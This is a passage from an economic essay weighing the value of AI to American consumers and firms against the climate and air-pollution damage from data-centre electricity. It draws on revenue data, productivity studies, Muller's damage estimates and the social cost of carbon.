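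OpenAI's annualised revenue was $50 billion in October, but this figure isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's because the two companies count some sales differently (Mills, 2026, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*). If a customer pays $100 for an AI service through a cloud provider, Anthropic records the full $100 as revenue and lists the provider's cut as an expense. OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales. Counted Anthropic's way, OpenAI's figure would be about $70 billion. The two companies' combined annualised revenue is therefore roughly $130 billion to $150 billion. It was $30 billion at the start of 2026, according to You and Bye (2026), *An update on AI’s most important number*.

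This growth may not last. Anthropic's sales growth slowed in the third quarter (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*), and the company warns of a further slowdown in its filing (Ehsan, 2026, *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion*).

Revenue is good evidence that surveys can't provide, because these customers have spent money. Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from charges for each token processed, and a smaller part from subscriptions, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). Unlike a subscriber, a firm that pays by the token has a reason to stop when the next request isn't worth its price, so metered sales are some evidence of the value of marginal use as well as total use. That reason is weaker when the employee who sends the request never sees the bill.

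The amount a firm pays for AI is roughly the least it expects to gain from it. That amount doesn't measure the firm's actual gain, on which the evidence is more mixed.

### What firms get

Many businesses use AI, but most don't use it much. Early in 2026, economists at eight institutions surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. *Will AI Investments Pay Off?* (Wells, 2026) reports that nearly 70% of the firms used AI, yet 89% reported no effect on productivity. The executives used it for an average of an hour and a half a week. In the United States, the Census Bureau's survey of businesses shows adoption rising, with larger firms generally ahead. But *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, a Federal Reserve research note by Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), describes use as shallow even where adoption is broad.

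Controlled experiments show much better results. *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, by the economist Imas, summarises dozens of studies available by March 2026. An AI assistant helped customer-support agents at a large software firm resolve 14% to 15% more problems per hour, and the least experienced agents gained 30% to 35%. Across three trials with nearly 5,000 software developers, those with an AI tool completed 26% more code changes. In a Swedish trial with about 106,000 women, radiologists who used AI to screen mammograms read 44% fewer scans and found 29% more cancers. The screening system is not a chatbot, but the trial measured its benefit directly instead of relying on people's opinions of it.

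Not every experiment has found that AI saves time. In early 2025, the research group METR gave 16 experienced developers 246 tasks and randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, but believed afterwards that it had made them 20% faster. The sample is small and the tools are out of date, so the slowdown is weak evidence about AI today. The misjudgement is more troubling, because many estimates of AI's value rely on what users believe it saves them.

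Studies of whole firms and labour markets fall between the optimistic trials and the sceptical executives:

- Data on over 12,000 European firms from 2019 to 2024 suggest that adopting AI raised labour productivity by 4%. The researchers matched the firms with comparable American ones to separate the effect of AI from other differences.
- Nearly 750 corporate finance chiefs gave answers that imply gains in 2025 of about 0.8% in finance and highly skilled services, and 0.4% in manufacturing, construction and other services. They expected the gains to roughly double in 2026.
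- Records for 25,000 Danish workers in exposed occupations show no change in earnings or hours two years after ChatGPT's launch, and rule out any effect above 2%.

Large gains on individual tasks shrink across a whole job, partly because jobs contain many tasks. Suppose a programmer spends 30% of the week writing code and AI doubles the speed. That saves at most 15% of the week, and the firm benefits only if colleagues can review the extra code or the programmer has something else useful to do. Some people will go home earlier, which benefits them but doesn't show up in the firm's accounts. Brynjolfsson adds that firms first have to spend time and money training staff and reorganising work, which statisticians don't count as output. Measured productivity can therefore fall before it rises, a pattern he calls the productivity J-curve.

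### From the firm to the whole economy

Estimates for the whole US economy differ far more than those for single firms. The table lists positions that Imas and Wells report. The dollar figures are calculated from the percentages, assuming an economy of about $30 trillion a year.

| Who holds it | Estimate | In dollars a year |
|---|---|---|
| Daron Acemoglu, MIT | Under 0.55% in total over ten years | Under $165 billion |
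| Penn Wharton Budget Model | 0.01 percentage points in 2025, 1.5% by 2035 | $3 billion, rising to $450 billion |
| St. Louis Fed | Up to 1.1–1.3% since ChatGPT's release | Up to $330–390 billion |
| Erik Brynjolfsson, Stanford | Productivity grew 2.7% in 2025, against a usual 1.4% | Up to $390 billion, if AI caused the whole difference |

Acemoglu reaches a low number by estimating which tasks current models can do profitably and how much they save on each, and he doubts that the total can be large. The St. Louis Fed figure depends on workers' own reports of time saved, and the developers in METR's study got theirs wrong. Brynjolfsson relies on official statistics, which show that output stayed strong in 2025 while revisions lowered the job count by 403,000. Jason Furman, an economist who had doubted that AI's effect was visible in such data, now agrees that it may be. But the official productivity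 growth rate for 2025, published in March, was 2.2%, not 2.7%. That cuts the difference from the usual rate to 0.8 points, or $240 billion, and one good year for productivity can have many causes.

If AI were driving the acceleration, productivity should pull ahead in the industries that use it most, such as information, finance and professional services. Soto and colleagues, economists at the Federal Reserve, found that productivity does grow faster in those industries, but that it did so before AI as well. As of July 2026, they saw no clear break in the trend. They also note that gains from earlier technologies of this kind took years to appear.

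The finance chiefs' figure of 0.4% to 0.8% is probably the most useful guide to 2025. Across the whole economy it would come to $120 billion to $240 billion, the same order of magnitude as the consumer total. But it is already out of date, as the firm surveys and labour records mostly describe the period before 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic together had less than a quarter of the revenue they have now. Either firms have since found much better uses for AI, or many of them are paying for gains they have yet to see.

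AI's contribution to economic growth doesn't belong in this comparison, because it measures the cost of building AI rather than the value of what AI produces. Wells reports that AI investment accounted for nearly 92% of US economic growth in the first half of 2025. Knightley (2026), an economist at the bank ING, attributes about a third of growth in 2026 to AI, mostly through the construction of data centres and power plants, with consumer spending on AI subscriptions still limited. A data centre adds the same amount to GDP in the year of its construction whether its computers are later used to help cure diseases or sit idle. The size of the contribution is also uncertain, since much of the equipment is imported. Soto and colleagues find that in quarters when imports jumped, they cancelled much of the investment's effect on growth.

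### Use that nobody chose

All of this evidence treats demand as a sign of value, which is valid only if people had a choice. When a search engine places an AI summary above its links, everyone who searches becomes a user without choosing to. The company can report these summaries as usage, but such counts are very weak evidence of what people want.

The Stanford surveys largely avoid this problem because they cover tools people know they use. The researchers suspect the total is too low because respondents forget the AI inside search results and customer-service lines. But the omission makes the total too low only if people like those features. A customer who would pay to reach a person instead of a chatbot gets negative value from the chatbot, and the surveys would not capture that either.

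### Demand driven by other people's demand

The social media experiments by Bursztyn and colleagues raise a deeper difficulty, because their participants did choose the product. Write u(1, X) for what a person gets from using a product when a share X of other people use it, and u(0, X) for what the same person gets from staying off it. Asking what somebody would accept to quit alone measures:

u(1, X) − u(0, X)

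But the value of the product's existence to its user is a comparison with a world in which nobody has it:

u(1, X) − u(0, 0)

The two measures are equal if staying off the product is equally pleasant however many others use it. If being the only one without TikTok is miserable, u(0, X) is negative, and the first measure overstates the benefit. Students wanted $55 to quit TikTok alone but would have paid $24 for everyone to quit. Taken at face value, these amounts imply that being left out was as bad for them as losing $79, and that they used TikTok mainly to avoid being left out.

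This experiment used real payments. Ninety-two per cent of TikTok users wanted to be paid to quit while others stayed, and 60% would have paid to have everyone quit, themselves included. For Instagram the shares were 86% and 46%. Only about half of those who began the surveys chose to take part in the deactivation study, so the exact percentages may not hold for all students. Still, the result shows that people's use of a product does not prove they are better off with it.

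Some of the same researchers have since tested whether AI works this way. In *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption*, Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues (2025) asked American parents of teenagers how much they would pay for a three-month premium AI subscription, worth $60, for their child. A few randomly chosen parents received either the subscription or cash depending on their answers, which gave parents a financial reason to answer honestly. Each parent gave a price for each of four situations, in which 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of other teenagers in their state used AI. The average price was more than 60% higher when 80% of other teenagers used AI than when 20% did.

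To check whether parents took other families' use of AI as a sign of its quality, the researchers told some parents in a separate group that 40% of teenagers used it and others that 80% did. The higher figure did not significantly change parents' opinion of AI's quality or their support for banning it in schools. Some parents instead read about a trial in which students who had used AI freely scored nearly 20% lower on quantitative reasoning once they lost access to it. These parents became much more pessimistic about AI, and 57% of them said they would prefer that no student used it, compared with 44% of the other parents. But they were willing to pay about as much for it as before.

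For AI in schools, more than a third of what parents would pay when most teenagers use it comes from other families' adoption. Applying the same discount to the whole Stanford total would reduce it from $183 billion to less than $115 billion. That discount is too large for the many uses of AI that involve no rivalry, but it may be too small for schoolwork, because a parent who would rather no student had AI places a negative value on it.

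Firms can fall into the same trap. In one set of field experiments that Imas describes, AI chatbots for customer service raised online sales by 16%. A shop that gains 16% is clearly right to pay for the chatbot. But if the extra sales came from a rival, which then has to buy a chatbot too, both shops pay for one and end up with the customers they started with. Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues suggest, without testing it, that fear of falling behind may likewise push companies into building more data centres than can be profitable.

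### Prices that investors help to pay

People also buy more of a product when somebody else covers part of its cost. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, cites press reports of accounts showing that OpenAI earned $13.07 billion in 2025 and spent $34 billion, or $2.60 for every dollar of revenue. Anthropic lost $104 billion over the first nine months of 2026, but $94 billion of that was an accounting adjustment related to financing. The remaining $10 billion or so is still a large loss on $33.2 billion of revenue.

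Both companies may well charge enough to cover the cost of running their current models and still lose money overall, because they spend heavily on developing the next ones. Anthropic reportedly told investors that it made an operating profit in the second quarter, though Mills notes that the figure left out share-based pay. By the third quarter it was making operating losses again. Free access is more clearly provided below cost. The AI company Perplexity gave a year's free use to students at colleges where at least 500 of them signed up, hoping to keep them as customers. Investors fund part of what these students gain, so a full account has to subtract the investors' losses from the users' benefit.

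The reconstructed Stanford curve gives a rough estimate of how much of the value to consumers would survive higher prices. If every user had to pay $20 more a month, more than half would leave. Yet the average surplus across all the original users would fall by only about $11 from $124.50, because those who left had valued AI so little. People generally ask more to give something up than they would pay to get it, so even more users would probably leave. Even so, low prices seem to explain much of the number of users but little of the total value. This holds less well for the heaviest users, who value AI most and also cost the most to serve. An extra $20 a month would cover little of the cost of serving somebody who runs several coding agents all day.

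## What does the damage cost, and how does that compare with the value?

American users would want to be paid roughly $183 billion a year to go without AI, and finance chiefs' answers suggest that US firms gained $120 billion to $240 billion from it in 2025. For comparison, the Carnegie Mellon economist Muller (2026) estimates in *Measuring the Impact of Data Centers in the United States Economy* that generating electricity for about 2,800 American data centres did $24.6 billion of damage in 2025. Greenhouse gases account for $20 billion of that, and air pollution that shortens lives for the other $4.6 billion.

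### From electricity to dollars

Muller estimated each site's yearly electricity use from a commercial database that lists the power its computers draw. Muller multiplied that power by the site's overhead for cooling and other equipment, the 8,760 hours in a year, and a load factor of 55%, because the computers don't always run at full power. A site with 50 MW of computers and 20% overhead would use 50 × 1.2 × 8,760 × 0.55, or about 289,000 megawatt-hours a year. All the sites together used 251 TWh, between 5% and 6% of US generation.

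To convert electricity use into emissions, Muller divided the total emissions of the power plants in each grid region by the total electricity they generated, including wind and nuclear power. Muller then applied that average rate to every data centre in the region.

Estimating deaths takes more work. The most harmful pollutant is fine particles, known as PM2.5, which are small enough to lodge deep in the lungs. Power plants emit some directly, and the sulphur dioxide and nitrogen oxides they emit form more of them downwind. A model called AP4 estimates how much the data centres' electricity raises the concentration of these particles in each county, and then calculates the extra deaths in each age group:

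Extra deaths = population × baseline death rate × (1 − 1/e^(β × increase in PM2.5))

The constant β comes from long-running studies that compare death rates in more and less polluted places. If 1,000 of a county's 100,000 residents die in a normal year and the concentration rises by 0.1 micrograms per cubic metre, a β of 0.0064 means the pollution causes about 0.6 extra deaths. That is a tiny effect for one county, but the particles travel hundreds of miles and reach cities with millions of people.

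Muller converted these deaths into dollars using the value of a statistical life, which measures what people will pay for small reductions in their risk of dying. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying this year, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. Economists infer such amounts from surveys and from the extra pay in dangerous jobs. Muller used $10 million, adjusted to 2025 prices, for everyone regardless of age or income. At that value, the $4.6 billion would correspond to about 460 early deaths a year.

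Carbon dioxide is simpler, because a tonne does the same climate damage wherever a plant emits it. Muller multiplied the tonnes by $190 per tonne, an estimate of the social cost of carbon that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) published in 2023.

The damage totals about 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. Commercial customers paid an average of 13.4 cents, so a price that included the damage would be about three-quarters higher. In Iowa, where the damage is 15 cents and the price is 11, the price would more than double.

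Electricity is a small part of the cost of providing AI, though. *Power Hungry* (Bogmans, Gomez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), estimates that electricity made up 1.6% of the expenses of large integrated companies such as Microsoft and Google in 2023, and 13% to 15% for companies that only run data centres. Paying for the damage would therefore have raised total costs by a little over 1% for the first group and 10% or 11% for the second.

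### How solid is the $24.6 billion?

Muller reports a range of $10 billion to $33 billion. Valuing carbon at $50 a tonne cuts the total to $9.9 billion. Running the computers at 75% of capacity instead of 55% raises it to $33.6 billion, and assuming a stronger link between particles and deaths raises it to $30.7 billion. Each of these cases changes only one assumption. If the last two changes are combined, the total is about $42 billion.

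Muller's emissions estimate may be somewhat too high. At $190 a tonne, $20 billion of climate damage implies about 105 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, or 420 grams per kilowatt-hour (380 if Muller counted in American short tons). The US grid average is 341 grams. Data centres cluster in regions with dirtier power, which could explain part of the gap. But Muller's figures for Virginia imply about 390 grams, while Bistline and colleagues use 282 for the part of the grid that includes Virginia. At the national average, the climate damage would be $16 billion.

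Muller's method uses average emissions, but the plants that run because of a new data centre are often gas plants. Replacing the average with gas would barely change the national total, because an efficient gas plant emits about 400 grams per kilowatt-hour, close to the figure Muller already uses. It would raise the figure for a state with cleaner power, such as Oregon. The total would be far too low if data centres keep coal plants open that would otherwise have closed. *Health-Informed Computing* (Han, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports that this is already happening in some regions. A kilowatt-hour from coal does about 19 cents of climate damage at $190 a tonne.

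Regional averages also miss power plants on a data centre's own site. Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Analyzing air pollution, health, economic risks from AI data centers* estimates $53 million to $99 million a year in health damage from one data centre with its own gas turbines in Loudoun County, Virginia. That is equal to 6% to 11% of Muller's $869 million figure for air pollution from all of Virginia's data centres. In Memphis, temporary turbines at a large AI data centre could do $160 million of health damage a year, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Advance AI with Cleaner Air and Healthier Outcomes*. That is close to the $172 million Muller estimates for air pollution damage from every data centre in Tennessee.

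Using an EPA screening model called COBRA, Han and colleagues put the health costs of US data centres at $6.7 billion in 2023. The centres used 176 TWh that year, so this works out to 3.8 cents per kilowatt-hour, about twice Muller's estimate of 1.8. Han and colleagues count asthma and other illness as well as deaths, and they include ozone and data centres' backup diesel generators. Muller counts only deaths from fine particles, partly to avoid double-counting people who fall ill and then die. However, COBRA's projections of power plant emissions reflect regulations as of 2018, so they may not match the plants now running. If Han and colleagues' rate is right, Muller's total rises to about $29 billion.

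Neither estimate covers chip and server manufacturing across the industry. Muller's climate figure counts only emissions from power plants, so it leaves out methane leaks from gas wells and pipelines.

### AI's part of the bill

Much of the $24.6 billion of damage doesn't come from AI. Muller's data include 121 cryptocurrency mines, which used 51 TWh and did $5.2 billion of damage, a fifth of the total. Muller roughly estimated AI's part by assuming that AI accounts for 15% of data centre electricity, a share taken from a report published in 2025. This gives 38 TWh and $3.7 billion of damage.

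The 15% is probably too low, because the IEA's growth rates imply that AI-focused sites used about a third of the world's data centre electricity in 2025. But Muller applied the 15% to a total that is too high, because it includes cryptocurrency mines. Excluding the mines and giving AI a third of the rest puts its damage at about $6.5 billion.

Muller compared the damage with what AI might add to US gross domestic product (GDP). The table repeats the comparison with the higher figure, again assuming an economy of $30 trillion.

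| AI's boost to US GDP | Gain per year | Damage as a share of the gain, at $3.7 billion | At $6.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $30 billion | 12% | 22% |
| 0.5% | $150 billion | 2.4% | 4% |
| 1% | $300 billion | About 1% | 2% |

Even if the largest data centres, known as hyperscale sites, ran only AI, their $10.7 billion of damage would equal only 7% of the value of a 0.5% boost to economic output.

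The gain is the less reliable number in each ratio. Muller didn't estimate it and offers the comparison only as a provisional check on scale. By the Penn Wharton Budget Model's estimate, AI added only about $3 billion in 2025, less than either damage figure. If that estimate is right and we count nothing else, AI failed the welfare test that year.

I don't think many people would count only GDP, since it leaves out most of what people gain from free chatbots, as well as what users abroad gain from requests that run on American servers. But GDP also overstates AI's value in one respect, because a firm that spends $60 on AI to produce another $100 of output gains only $40.

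The damage will grow. Muller finds that sites already planned in late 2025 would use another 210 TWh and cause $20.8 billion of damage a year, a third of it in Virginia. Han and colleagues expect the health costs alone to reach between $11.7 billion and $20.9 billion in 2028, with about 1,300 deaths a year in the high case.

### The IMF's world estimate

Bogmans and colleagues used a model of the whole world economy to estimate how much AI adds to emissions. They projected the economy to 2030 without an AI boom, then compared this with a projection in which the information technology sector became more productive, by just enough that its electricity use matched forecasts from McKinsey and JP Morgan. In the model, AI adds 1.7 billion tonnes of greenhouse gas emissions between 2025 and 2030 under current energy policies, or 1.3 billion if governments subsidise wind and solar power. These totals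 include emissions from the wider economic growth that AI causes.

They valued the damage from each tonne at $39, the median of more than 1,800 published estimates. That puts the total damage at $51 billion to $66 billion, or 1.3% to 1.7% of what AI adds to world output over the period. At the $190 per tonne Muller used, the damage is $247 billion to $323 billion, or 6% to 8% of what AI adds.

The low ratio is weaker evidence than it looks because the model assumes the benefit. Bogmans and colleagues calculated how much more productive the technology sector would have to be to use the forecast amount of electricity, and the model derives the extra output from that higher productivity. If companies built the data centres and got little from them, the model would still show a large gain. The model also leaves out air pollution. It adds to Muller's work by comparing global emissions with and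 without AI to measure the increase.

### What is a tonne of carbon dioxide worth?

Carbon makes up four-fifths of Muller's total, so the dollar value assigned to a tonne of it matters more than any other number. Published values range from tens of dollars to thousands, for both ethical and empirical reasons.

One reason is the discount rate, the percentage by which economists reduce the value of a future loss for each year until it happens. At 2% a year, $100 of damage a century from now counts as about $14 today. At 3% it counts as $5, and at 7% as 12 cents. A lower discount rate explains part of the increase from a US government estimate of about $50 in 2021 to $190 in 2023.

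Economists also disagree about how much warming hurts the economy. Earlier studies implied that a permanent rise of 1°C cuts world output by 1% to 3%. Bilal and Känzig (2024), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Climate Change*, put the loss at over 20%, which gives a social cost of carbon above $1,200. They studied years when the whole planet was warm, while most earlier work compared warm and cool years in individual countries. Planet-wide warmth brings more extreme weather, so they probably capture harm that the older studies miss. But they had to infer the effect of lasting warming from a limited number of temporary swings, so I would treat $1,200 as a serious possibility rather than a new standard.

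Estimates of the cost of climate change can be too low because they omit some damage. Until this year they gave the ocean a value of zero, according to Inside Climate News' *Ocean Damage Nearly Doubles the Cost of Climate Change*. A study published in January estimated the cost of lost coral, disrupted fisheries and wrecked coastal infrastructure at nearly $2 trillion a year. An outside researcher interviewed in van Deelen's *With the ocean included, the social cost of carbon doubles* (2026) found the study convincing but wanted better values for different marine ecosystems.

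The table shows how these disagreements affect the figures for AI. In the US column, only the value of carbon in the $6.5 billion estimate varies, so each entry includes about $1.2 billion for air pollution.

| Damage per tonne | Where the value comes from | AI in US data centres, 2025 | Share of a 0.5% GDP gain | IMF's extra emissions, 2025–2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $39 | Median of published estimates | $2.3 billion | 1.5% | $51–66 billion |
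| $84 | Ye and colleagues | $3.6 billion | 2% | $109–143 billion |
| $190 | EPA, 2023 | $6.5 billion | 4% | $247–323 billion |
| $1,200 | Bilal and Känzig | $35 billion | 23% | $1.6–2.0 trillion |

Each tonne emitted would have to do about $4,200 of damage for the total to equal even the low end of the finance chiefs' gain, $120 billion. So if the gain is anywhere near that size, AI's total benefit exceeds its energy damage under nearly every estimate in the literature.

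One exception is *The ultimate carbon cost of a ChatGPT query* (Kron, 2026), which uses about $27,000 a tonne. That figure comes from research that adds up the harm from fossil carbon over a million years without discounting, scaled to today's world output. At that price, the damage from AI would outweigh its value, but the same would be true of almost everything else that runs on fossil fuel.

In May 2025 Jeffrey Clark, then the White House's acting head of regulatory policy, told US federal agencies to stop putting a dollar value on climate damage except where a law requires it, and predicted that such cases would be "few to none". Clark (2025), in *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154*, argues that the uncertainties are too great, and that highly uncertain dollar figures mislead people when agencies weigh them against more certain costs. The uncertainties he lists include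 discount rates, future growth, and whether emissions are changing the climate at all. Chemnick (2025) reported in *White House bars agencies from using social cost of carbon* that the guidance revoked the $190 figure.

On 12 January 2026 the EPA similarly announced that it would stop putting a money value on the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *EPA Ceased Monetization of Public Health Benefits in Air Regulations* (2026). The announcement came with a rule on new combustion turbines, which data centres are installing on their own sites. The agency said it would keep quantifying emissions until it trusted the modelling enough to put a money value on the harm, Health Policy Watch reported in *Monetary cost of air pollution's health impacts dropped from EPA assessments*. A month later President Trump revoked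 the 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger health, which had obliged the government to regulate them. Tandon, Keating and colleagues (2026) expected several legal challenges, in *What does Trump's repeal of US 'endangerment finding' mean for climate action?*

Clark is right that the estimates are very uncertain, as the table shows, but not knowing whether a tonne costs $39 or $1,200 is a poor reason to leave the cost out. If an agency adds up a power plant's benefits in dollars but has no dollar figure for its harm, it will in practice treat the harm as zero, and none of these economists found a cost of zero.

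### The damage done by one request

The same arithmetic works for a single use. At the US average of 341 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, one of Hausfather's agent prompts, at 150 Wh, emits 51 grams, which does about 1 cent of climate damage at $190 a tonne. Google's median chat prompt, at 0.24 Wh, emits 0.08 grams and does about 0.0016 cents of damage, so a million of them do about $16. Air pollution, at Muller's rate, adds roughly a quarter to each damage figure. Training would add more, but nobody outside the companies can calculate well how much.

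At $1,200 a tonne, the agent prompt causes 6 cents of climate damage. At Kron's $27,000 a tonne, a complex request of 30,000 tokens causes 36 cents of damage. That is the highest estimate here, and it is less than many of the professionals who use these tools earn in a minute.

The average request does little damage, but many requests may not be worth even that. Kron's example is the internal rankings of employees by AI use, where staff at Meta used about 60 trillion tokens. Kron calculates that this emitted 26,400 tonnes of carbon dioxide, for no real benefit. At $190 a tonne, the damage would be $5 million. The tonnage is probably far too high, because Kron assumes that every token takes the same computation, while most of an agent's tokens are cache reads, which take much less. At the rate per token implied by Hausfather's log, the same tokens would emit about 1,100 tonnes and do about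 $200,000 of damage.

Pointless AI use wastes resources, but environmental damage is a small part of the loss. By Couch's estimate, a dollar spent on Anthropic's models uses about 75 Wh, which does about half a cent of climate damage. If the output is useless, society loses that half a cent plus most of a dollar in chips, buildings and staff time that could have gone elsewhere.

A light user who sends ten ordinary prompts a day does about half a cent of climate damage a month. Even the quarter of users who would give up AI for a month for $1 value it at up to 200 times that damage. Automatic uses that nobody asked for, whose value may be zero or negative, and long agent sessions that achieve nothing could be worth less than the damage they do. Use at Hausfather's pace does about $70 of climate damage a year, which a person with a flat subscription never sees.

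### Gains in one place, harm in another

Muller's state figures show that the income and the damage from data centres can differ widely. Data centres in Virginia cause 17% of the national damage, but the state earns less than 3% of the data processing industry's GDP. California earns 37% of that GDP, and its data centres cause 2% of the damage. In North Dakota, the damage from data centres' electricity is more than five times what the industry adds to the state's economy.

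The tables show that hosting data centres and earning money from them are different activities, but they don't show that Virginians suffer 17% of the harm. Muller assigns damage to the state where the data centre stands, regardless of where the harm occurs, and most of the damage comes from carbon dioxide, which harms the whole world. The GDP figures record where the industry earns its income, not where people use its services.

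Han and colleagues estimate that air pollution from data centres cost the average US household $47 in health costs in 2023, and households in the worst-hit county about seven times as much. Several of the worst-hit counties are in West Virginia, where coal plants supply power to data centres across the state line. Pollution from backup generators in Virginia also spreads beyond the counties that host them. If the generators emit a tenth of what their permits allow, households in Loudoun County, which has the most data centres, each bear about $30 a year, while those in Montgomery County, across the river in Maryland, bear $47.

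Across the country, those generators do $220 million to $300 million of damage a year. In *A crash course on US air pollution*, Masley compares this with the roughly $1.2 billion a year in local tax that data centres pay in the two Northern Virginia counties with the most of them. The counties collect the tax, but much of the damage falls on people who can't vote there.

Some of this harm is cheap to avoid. Han and colleagues simulated a large technology company moving work among its 13 US data centres to reduce health damage, based on how much it would cause at each place and hour. They assumed every site could take up to one and a half times its usual load. Health costs fell by about a quarter and the company's electricity bill by about 3%. Moving work to cut carbon alone raised health costs slightly, because places with low-carbon power aren't always those where pollution reaches the fewest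 people.

Climate damage reaches people furthest from its source. Burke, Zahid and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Nature* that US emissions since 1990 have done $500 billion of damage in India and $330 billion in Brazil, with wide margins of error. Losing a dollar usually hurts people more there than in California, and the ratios above don't allow for this. Suppose the climate harm from AI in US data centres fell entirely on people with a tenth of the income of those who gain, and a dollar mattered ten times as much to them. The $5.3 billion of carbon damage would then count as $53 billion, and AI's damage would rise from 4% to more than a third of a 0.5% GDP gain. The gain would still be larger, but the damage would be substantial.

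No mechanism exists for the winners to compensate losers in other countries. According to Nature Asia, Burke and colleagues caution that the damage they calculate isn't automatically a debt, because compensation is a moral and legal question.

### Harm to people who are not yet born

Most of the harm from a tonne of carbon dioxide lies in the future. *$10 Trillion in Carbon Cost* reports estimates by Burke and colleagues that a tonne emitted in 1990 had done about $180 of damage by 2020 and will do another $1,840 by 2100. A person who uses an AI agent today benefits now, but most of the people harmed by the resulting emissions will have had no say in the matter.

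Discounting future damage may make this comparison look better than it is. The usual defence is that people in 2100 will probably be richer than we are, so a dollar will mean less to them, and that they will inherit whatever AI helps to discover. Both points have some force, but the second covers only uses with lasting benefits. A new drug or a better battery stays useful for as long as the carbon dioxide does harm, while an email drafted by a chatbot does not. The first point weakens if warming does as much damage as Bilal and Känzig estimate, since future people may then be much less rich than the defence assumes.

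The choice of discount rate can decide the comparison by itself. Under Clark's memo, American agencies that are still legally required to price climate damage must return to guidance from 2003, which uses rates of 3% and 7%. At 7%, a disaster that costs a trillion dollars a century from now counts as about $1 billion today, so almost nothing that happens to our great-grandchildren can affect the result. At a zero rate, as Kron's figure shows, small harms over a million years outweigh anything people need now. I find a rate around 2% easier to defend than either extreme, though that is partly a judgment about what we owe to later people, which data can't settle.

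### Can money measure these things?

Some people object to comparing damage and value in dollars. They argue that one person's convenience can't outweigh another's death from dirty air, and that pricing both only makes the trade look acceptable.

The value of a statistical life is easier to defend than its name suggests, because it reflects what people pay to avoid small risks to themselves. But the residents downwind of a coal plant in West Virginia didn't accept a risk in return for better AI, and the $10 million figure isn't evidence that they did. Someone who thinks consent is what matters has a good reason to object to the calculation, however large the benefits are.

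It is harder to say what should replace it. Legal limits on pollution are the obvious candidate, but fine particles do harm even below those limits, as Han and colleagues point out, so any limit above zero accepts some deaths. A limit of zero would rule out most of today's electricity, including the supply to hospitals. Somebody has to decide how much harm is acceptable for which purposes, even if they refuse to use numbers. W. Kip Viscusi, who helped develop the US government's method of pricing health risks, told Newsday that dropping the method would undermine the rationale for all health, safety and environmental regulation, and would assign zero value to the lives that rules are expected to save.

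Money is a worse measure of losses that nobody can replace. The ocean study counts a dead coral reef as lost income and lost value to people, and a reader who thinks the reef matters for its own sake will find that figure too low, however high it is. I don't know of a way to include that view in the ratios, but it can reasonably change the burden of proof. Someone who thinks money can't measure part of the loss will want much stronger evidence that a given use of AI is worth having, and that nobody could have run it on cleaner power.

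## Does AI cut or add emissions in the rest of the economy?

The IEA expects data centres to emit about 350 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2035, but AI also changes emissions elsewhere in the economy. Engineers cut emissions by using it to run furnaces on less fuel and to fit more wind power onto the grid. If AI makes people richer, they will buy more goods, travel more and heat bigger homes, and fossil fuels will supply much of the energy. Either effect could be larger than the emissions from data centres.

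### What AI could save

The IEA's *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (2026) estimates that known uses of AI in industry, transport and buildings could save 13.5 exajoules (EJ) of energy in 2035, or about 3,750 TWh. That is roughly what Indonesia uses in a year, or 3% of all the energy that reaches the world's homes, vehicles and factories. If emissions also fell by 3%, the world would emit a little over 1 billion tonnes less carbon dioxide a year, about three times what data centres would emit.

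Industry could provide as much as 8 EJ of this. A steelmaker, for example, can train a model on data from its blast furnaces to forecast their temperature, then adjust the fuel and materials in advance. The IEA thinks such tools could cut energy costs by 3% to 10% in the industries that use the most energy.

These savings depend on companies and governments removing the barriers that now keep most of the tools in small projects. AI models need data to learn from, but only about 43% of the world's electricity meters and 10% to 15% of its gas meters are smart meters. Many regulated utilities earn an approved return on the equipment they buy, so a new power line can pay them better than software that gets more out of an existing one. Energy companies surveyed by the IEA most often named a lack of digital skills among their staff as the main obstacle. New inventions could raise the total, since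 the IEA counted only existing uses. But cheaper heating or freight could encourage people to use more of it, which would cancel part of the saving.

Stern, Romani and colleagues (2025) estimate much larger cuts in *Green and intelligent*. Nicholas Stern is the economist who led the British government's 2006 review of the economics of climate change. According to the LSE's *New study finds AI could reduce global emissions annually*, they estimate that AI could cut emissions from electricity, meat and dairy, and cars by 3.2 to 5.4 billion tonnes of CO2-equivalent a year by 2035. That is 9 to 15 times what the IEA expects data centres to emit.

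New products tend to spread along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as the market fills up. Stern and colleagues drew such curves for low-carbon products, using the history of similar technologies. They estimated how much AI would speed up adoption by making each product cheaper, more attractive or easier to get. AI might help researchers find alternative proteins with better taste and texture, for example, or cheaper materials for car batteries. Suppose alternative proteins would reach 10% of the market by 2035 without AI and 16% with it. They would attribute to AI the emissions avoided by the extra 6 percentage points.

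Nobody can yet check how much AI speeds up these curves, so the estimate depends heavily on the team's judgement. The saving may also be temporary, because if AI only brings forward a change that was coming anyway, the yearly saving shrinks as the slower curve catches up. Stern and colleagues left out rebound effects and AI's use in high-emitting activities because they wanted to know how large the cuts could be.

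They also criticise two earlier studies, by Microsoft with PwC and by Google with BCG, because companies that sell AI produced them without disclosing all their methods. Yet the Google study's range of 2.6 to 5.3 billion tonnes by 2030 is very close to theirs. The IEA's figure is much lower, probably because it covers energy saved by existing tools but leaves out new products that replace old ones.

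### Savings so far

Real deployments offer more modest evidence, and few include emissions measurements. In eight European countries, AI manages more than 1.5 million heating, ventilation and air-conditioning devices in 250,000 buildings. Together, these devices can cut demand by 2 GW when the grid is under strain. This helps prevent blackouts, but much of the reduction may only shift electricity use to another hour, and the effect on emissions depends on which power plants run instead.

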